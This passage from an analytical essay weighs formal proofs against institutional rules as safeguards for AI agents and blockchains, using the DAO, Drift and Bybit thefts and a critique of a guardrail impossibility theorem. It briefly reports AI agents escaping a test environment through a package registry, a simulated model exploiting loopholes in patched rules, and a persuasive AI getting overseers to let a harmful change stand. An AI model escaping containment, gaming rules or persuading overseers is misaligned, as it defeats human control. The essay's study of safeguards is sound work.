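The first premise is also wrong about many institutional rules. Evelyn Gregory's six-day company fitted the words of the tax statute, but the Supreme Court considered the statute's purpose and taxed her anyway. The guard applies its rules without considering their purpose. If it has a separate limit for each account and the agent opens a second account, the guard allows the payment.

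Proofs are therefore less exposed than institutional rules in some cases and more exposed in others. A proof's guarantee holds without exception within its scope but gives no protection outside it. People can reinterpret an institutional rule to fit any case that comes up, but an adversary can also evade or break the rule in any of those cases.

### One limit, enforced in two ways

| | Guard with a proof | Staff policy |
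|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to pay out 400 | The guard refuses | The money goes, and the laboratory can punish the buyer |
| Persuasion and bribery | Work only on people who can change or bypass the guard | Work on anyone who applies the policy |
| A case nobody foresaw | The guard does whatever its code does | Someone decides what the policy should mean |
| Repair | Quick to reprogram, slower to prove again | Quick for one director, slow for a parliament |
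| Undoing a loss | Needs someone outside the guard | A court can order repayment, if any money is left |

*All smart contracts are ambiguous* (Grimmelmann, 2019) contrasts legal contracts with *smart contracts*, programs that carry out an agreement automatically and are meant to prevent a breach. A legal contract relies on a court to act after a breach, and the losing party may flee, hide assets or never have had any. A thief with $50,000 in savings can lose at most $50,000 to a fine, so a fine alone won't deter the theft of $1 million. An AI agent has no savings, and nobody can imprison it. A court can punish the agent's operator, but this doesn't restrain an agent that the operator can't control.

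Institutions can also prevent harm, for example by requiring a licence or a second signature before anyone acts. The adversary then has a reason to try to influence the people who sign. Grimmelmann points out that threats and bribes have no effect on a vending machine but may well work on the technician who has the key to its coin box.

Thieves took that route in April 2026 against Drift, a trading exchange on the Solana blockchain. *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key*, a briefing by the law firm Travers Smith, describes how they posed as a trading firm, met Drift's contributors at conferences in several countries and deposited more than $1 million of their own money to win trust. They then obtained what amounted to a signed blank cheque from the council that controlled the exchange's settings. They used it to make Drift accept a worthless token as security, removed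 the limits on withdrawals, and took about $285 million in twelve minutes. A proof that Drift's code enforced its withdrawal limits would not have stopped them, because they had the power to remove the limits.

The theft of about $1.4 billion from another exchange, Bybit, in February 2025 was similar. Senior staff approved every transfer, according to S&P Global's *Bybit hack underlines importance of cyber resilience* (2025).

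People are more useful than code when something happens that nobody planned for. Grimmelmann describes a case about a shipment of frozen chicken. The buyer had meant young birds for frying, while the seller thought any chicken would do. The court looked at dictionaries, trade usage, government standards and market prices, found evidence on both sides, and ruled against the buyer, who had the burden of proof. The process was slow and its outcome hard to predict, but it settled the question. A smart contract can't inspect goods, so it needs an *oracle*, a person or data feed that reports whether the seller has delivered. The contract accepts the oracle's report as true, and a proof about the contract's code doesn't show that the report is correct.

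Institutions can sometimes repair damage quickly if few people have to agree. After the theft from KelpDAO's bridge, about $71 million of the proceeds ended up on Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Three days later, Arbitrum's Security Council moved that money out of the thieves' reach without their key. According to Arbitrum's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), the council replaced one of the network's programs with a version that could impersonate any sender, transferred the money in the thieves' name, and then restored the original program. Nine of the council's twelve members can authorise such a step.

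Users on Arbitrum's forum mostly approved, but several asked what would stop the council from doing this to somebody innocent, since it had published no criteria for using the power. One of them contrasted the council with Aave, a lending service hurt by the same theft, which makes decisions through a slower vote. The user said Aave couldn't change its settings before the damage spread. But a slow vote is harder to hijack. An attacker who deceived nine members of Arbitrum's council, as the thieves deceived Drift's, could take money from anyone on the network.

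### The DAO theft

In 2016, Ethereum's users had to decide whether to let a program's result stand or reverse a theft. The program was The DAO, an investment fund. Members bought tokens and voted on what to fund, and they could leave with their share by calling a function named "split".

The function moved the member's money before setting their balance to zero. On 17 June an attacker called it, then called it again from inside the first call. The balance had not changed yet, so the DAO paid again. A member with a share of 10 who nested three calls would receive 30. Buterin (2016) announced the attack the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*. Travers Smith puts the loss at about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth $50–60 million and about a third of the fund.

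The code ran exactly as its programmers had written it, so a proof that Ethereum executes programs faithfully would have held throughout the theft. An engineer who tried to prove that no member could take out more than their share would have found the bug, because it made that proof impossible.

The DAO's own code kept the thief from withdrawing the money for at least 27 days, because it had gone into a new fund, a "child" of the DAO. Defenders used this time to attack the DAO themselves. BitMEX's *Revisiting “The DAO”* records that on 21 June they drained about 8.1 million ether through the same bug to keep it safe. They could also have attacked the thief's child fund, but the thief could have attacked back. BitMEX thinks the two sides might have kept splitting funds forever, leaving the money stuck.

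Motherboard described two other options at the time. In a *soft fork*, the people who run Ethereum's computers would refuse any transaction that moved the stolen money, which they could do without everyone's consent. In a *hard fork*, they would change the ledger itself to give the money back, but this needed the whole community to agree and risked splitting Ethereum in two.

Reaching a decision was hard. A week after the theft, Szilágyi (2016), in *DAO Wars*, noted that agreement required a "surprising amount of debate". By 15 July there was a detailed plan for a hard fork, but Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that there was no right decision and that the Ethereum Foundation couldn't make it alone. A vote among ether holders would determine whether the foundation's software adopted the fork by default. Wilcke also warned that the fork would soon become impractical.

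The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the theft. It moved about 12 million ether, including what the defenders had rescued, into a program from which investors could reclaim their money. Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, reported that roughly 85 per cent of miners, who add new transactions to the ledger, had joined the new version. The software included an option to refuse the fork.

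Some did, and kept running the old ledger, on which the thief still had the money, under the name Ethereum Classic. Ethereum Classic's declaration of independence committed them to a blockchain free from censorship and outside interference. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) replied, in effect, that they were free to do this, but that the foundation would put its own effort into the new version.

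Both sides had a point, because the fork returned money to its owners but also broke a promise that many users thought the technology guaranteed. Under Ethereum's rules, only an account's own key or code could move its ether. An engineer could have proved this, and the proof would have been valid until the community changed the rules. A majority that can change the rules to recover stolen money can also change them to take money from someone it dislikes. Grimmelmann concludes that a program's meaning depends on an agreement about how to run it, and that no program can guarantee that people will keep to that agreement.

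### If nobody could have reversed the theft

The fork worked because the stolen money was an entry in a ledger and had stayed in one place for a month. If the attacker had been able to withdraw it immediately and sell it to thousands of strangers, the community would have had to either take ether from people who had bought it honestly or leave investors about a third short. The defenders could still have rescued the rest by using the bug themselves, which didn't require a vote.

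After the Bybit theft, some people called for another reversal. Sherwood News' *Massive Bybit hack spurs cold wallet worries and ethereum rollback debate* quotes the Ethereum developer Tim Beiko, who called the idea "technically intractable". Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* explains that a true rollback would cancel every transaction since the theft, including those of uninvolved people. The 2016 fork avoided this by moving the balances of a short list of accounts. As more people rely on a system, the same institution becomes less able to undo a loss.

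Many harms cannot be undone by a vote, such as an attacker publishing a secret or someone dying because a machine overheated. Reinterpreting a rule after such a harm can only help prevent the next one, so the safeguard has to work the first time. That favours a proof, because an engineer can cover every input the model allows before anyone switches the system on, while people usually discover how a new law fails only after it takes effect.

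But proofs have this advantage only if someone can specify the harm. If the specification is wrong, the first failure is just as permanent with a proof as without one. In that case, a cautious institution may do better by keeping the system switched off.

### A theorem about guardrails

Comparing proofs with institutional rules would be pointless if a theorem showed that every finite set of safeguards fails. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), published in *IEEE Security & Privacy* in May 2026, appears to offer such a theorem. According to a press release from NIST, the American standards agency where Vassilev works, the paper proves that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every adversarial prompt. A *guardrail* here is any filter, policy or classifier that determines what an AI system will respond to.

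Vassilev starts from a policy that forbids certain prompts. There are infinitely many of these, because anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence. A checker *C* accepts a statement *T* if it receives a valid proof *p* of it, written *C*(*T*, *p*) = 1. The theorem is that every checker misses some truth about the forbidden prompts. In other words, there is a true statement *T* for which

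$$C(T,p)\neq 1\quad\text{for every }p.$$

In Vassilev's proof, the truth *T* that the checker misses is the statement that every program that prints the forbidden prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits. Suppose the checker accepted a proof of such a statement for *n* = 1,000,000. Someone could then write a short program that searches all forbidden prompts and proofs until it finds a proof of this kind that the checker accepts, and prints the prompt it is about. The program needs about 20 bits to store *n*, plus a fixed amount of code, say 10,000 bits. A program of about 10,020 bits would then print a prompt that was proved to need more than a million, which is a contradiction. The checker therefore never accepts such a proof, although infinitely many of the statements are true.

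This argument relies on Chaitin's theorem, as Hasan's did, and the theorem concerns how complex a prompt is, not whether it gets through. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", infinitely many of the forbidden prompts are too complex for any checker to prove how complex they are, yet a one-line filter blocks them all. In Vassilev's version of the proof, the short program also has to identify the forbidden prompts itself, which is what guardrails supposedly can't do. Finally, a finite filter that refuses every prompt is useless but can't be jailbroken, so the conclusion needs an assumption about usefulness that the theorem doesn't contain.

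Vassilev adds a version for real AI systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. But there are finitely many such prompts, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle, and a filter that used it would miss none. Vassilev rightly says that nobody has the resources to go through them all, but that difficulty comes from the number of prompts, not from Gödel's theorem.

The limit that Pérez-Acle proved for gatekeepers applies to guardrails that decide which programs an AI agent may run. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a similar result, and also that a finite blacklist can't block every dangerous program, because there are infinitely many. A guardrail that also blocks some harmless programs can still block every dangerous one.

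None of these theorems affects the spending guard's proof. They don't defeat legal rules either, since a judge is not a fixed checker of formal proofs and a legislature can change the law.

Vassilev's informal argument is better than the theorem, and it applies to law. Chatbot guardrails depend on interpreting what people mean, and language is ambiguous. "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A statute that forbids "helping" someone to attack a bank raises the same difficulty. NIST's release passes on sensible advice to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails, and prepare to limit the damage and recover. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than the attacker has, which is also why moving an attack elsewhere can help a defender. Patching alone may not achieve that aim, since the model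 in Liu and colleagues' simulation kept finding loopholes in the patched airline rules.

### What each needs from the other

Every proof depends on human decisions. Someone at the laboratory chose the figure of 100, and someone decided that the buyers needed a guard. An organisation also has to keep the proof's model of the system accurate. Kang and Kim trace the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 to a package registry, a service that supplies software to programs inside the test environment. The testers had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but the agents could also make it send requests to other servers. No proof about the testers' model would have prevented this.

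Institutions can gain a lot from proofs. A tax office that audits one return in ten doesn't check the other nine, but a regulator that required every laboratory to submit a proof about its spending guard could run a proof checker on all the proofs. It wouldn't have to trust the laboratories' engineers, and nobody could bribe the checker. The regulator's staff would still have to read the specification and visit laboratories to confirm that each one runs the program it submitted. They would have fewer things to inspect, but an adversary would know exactly which inspectors to deceive.

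To use proofs like this, institutions have to write requirements that a certificate can settle. Pérez-Acle shows that some ordinary duties are harder to check than prohibitions, whose violations a gatekeeper can at least observe. If a program must eventually answer every customer, watching it run can't show whether it meets that duty, because a customer still waiting may get an answer tomorrow and the next customer may never get one. No procedure can confirm every program that meets this duty, or every program that breaks it.

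Secrecy is equally hard to enforce. Suppose a program must publish the same report whichever of two secret memos it receives. The two versions of the report may match so far and differ later. If one version stops early, the gatekeeper may not be able to tell whether the program has finished or is only slow.

A deadline removes the difficulty in principle, because a gatekeeper can always decide whether a program complies with a rule that covers only a fixed number of steps. For some programs, though, this takes about as long as running them to the deadline. "Reply within 30 days" is therefore a better legal requirement than "reply eventually" for machines as well as people. Where a deadline makes no sense, a regulator could still, like the eBPF verifier, accept only programs that have been proved to comply.

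### Institutions first, or proofs first?

People who put institutions first can point to the thefts at Drift and Bybit, where the thieves worked through the people who approved transactions. Better signing procedures might have prevented more of the losses than another proof would have. A company in a hurry can also deploy an AI system with no proof, and only an institution can stop it. Many of the harms that matter most, such as manipulation, have no formal specification, so people will have to judge them case by case. Travers Smith adds that even exchanges built on self-executing code now publish ordinary terms of use that say which country's law applies.

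This case is strong for today's adversaries, but the thefts support it less clearly than they seem to. S&P Global notes that the biggest earlier thefts exploited flaws in code or in the bridges between blockchains. If code gets harder to break, thieves will probably target people instead, so the pattern is partly a sign that technical protection works.

On the other side, Tegmark and Omohundro hold that only proofs will restrain an AI system far more capable than people. Institutions have to notice a breach, understand it and respond, and such a system could outpace them at every stage. Drift lost its money in twelve minutes, while Ethereum's users needed 33 days to agree on a response to a publicly visible theft. Institutions also work through persuasion, and a superhuman system might be more persuasive than anyone arguing against it, whereas no argument can get the spending guard to approve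 more than $100.

But someone can still persuade the laboratory to replace the guard. A plan to run powerful AI systems only behind verified gatekeepers also needs governments or companies to insist on it, and Ammann has conceded that international agreement has become less likely. So the proof-first position relies on institutions at least until the gatekeepers are in place, and afterwards too if anyone keeps the power to change them.

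Its supporters could remove that power. If nobody could change the guard, an adversary would have nobody to persuade, but nobody could correct the specification either, and a mistake like the one about separate accounts would become permanent. An Ethereum that nobody could alter would have left the DAO's attacker with the money. Buterin's advice on the day of the theft reflected both worries. He encouraged work on formal verification and told programmers to avoid contracts holding more than about $10 million, unless the community could easily fork the system if a bug appeared.

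A proof can also protect the time an institution needs to respond to a theft. The DAO's investors got their money back largely because its code held the stolen ether for 27 days. Drift had no such delay, because changes took effect as soon as its council approved them. Suppose Drift had limited withdrawals to 1 per cent of its deposits a day, and an engineer had proved that nobody, including the council, could raise the limit with less than a week's notice. Drift held about $550 million, so the thieves could have taken at most $5.5 million on the first day and about $37 million in a week. Honest customers would also have had to wait for their money, which many would dislike.

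This arrangement depends less on people than an ordinary law does. Someone has to notice within a week that the change is wrong and cancel it, but people don't have to be faster than the adversary or resist persuasion at every moment. A sufficiently persuasive AI system might still convince everyone to let the week pass without cancelling the change.
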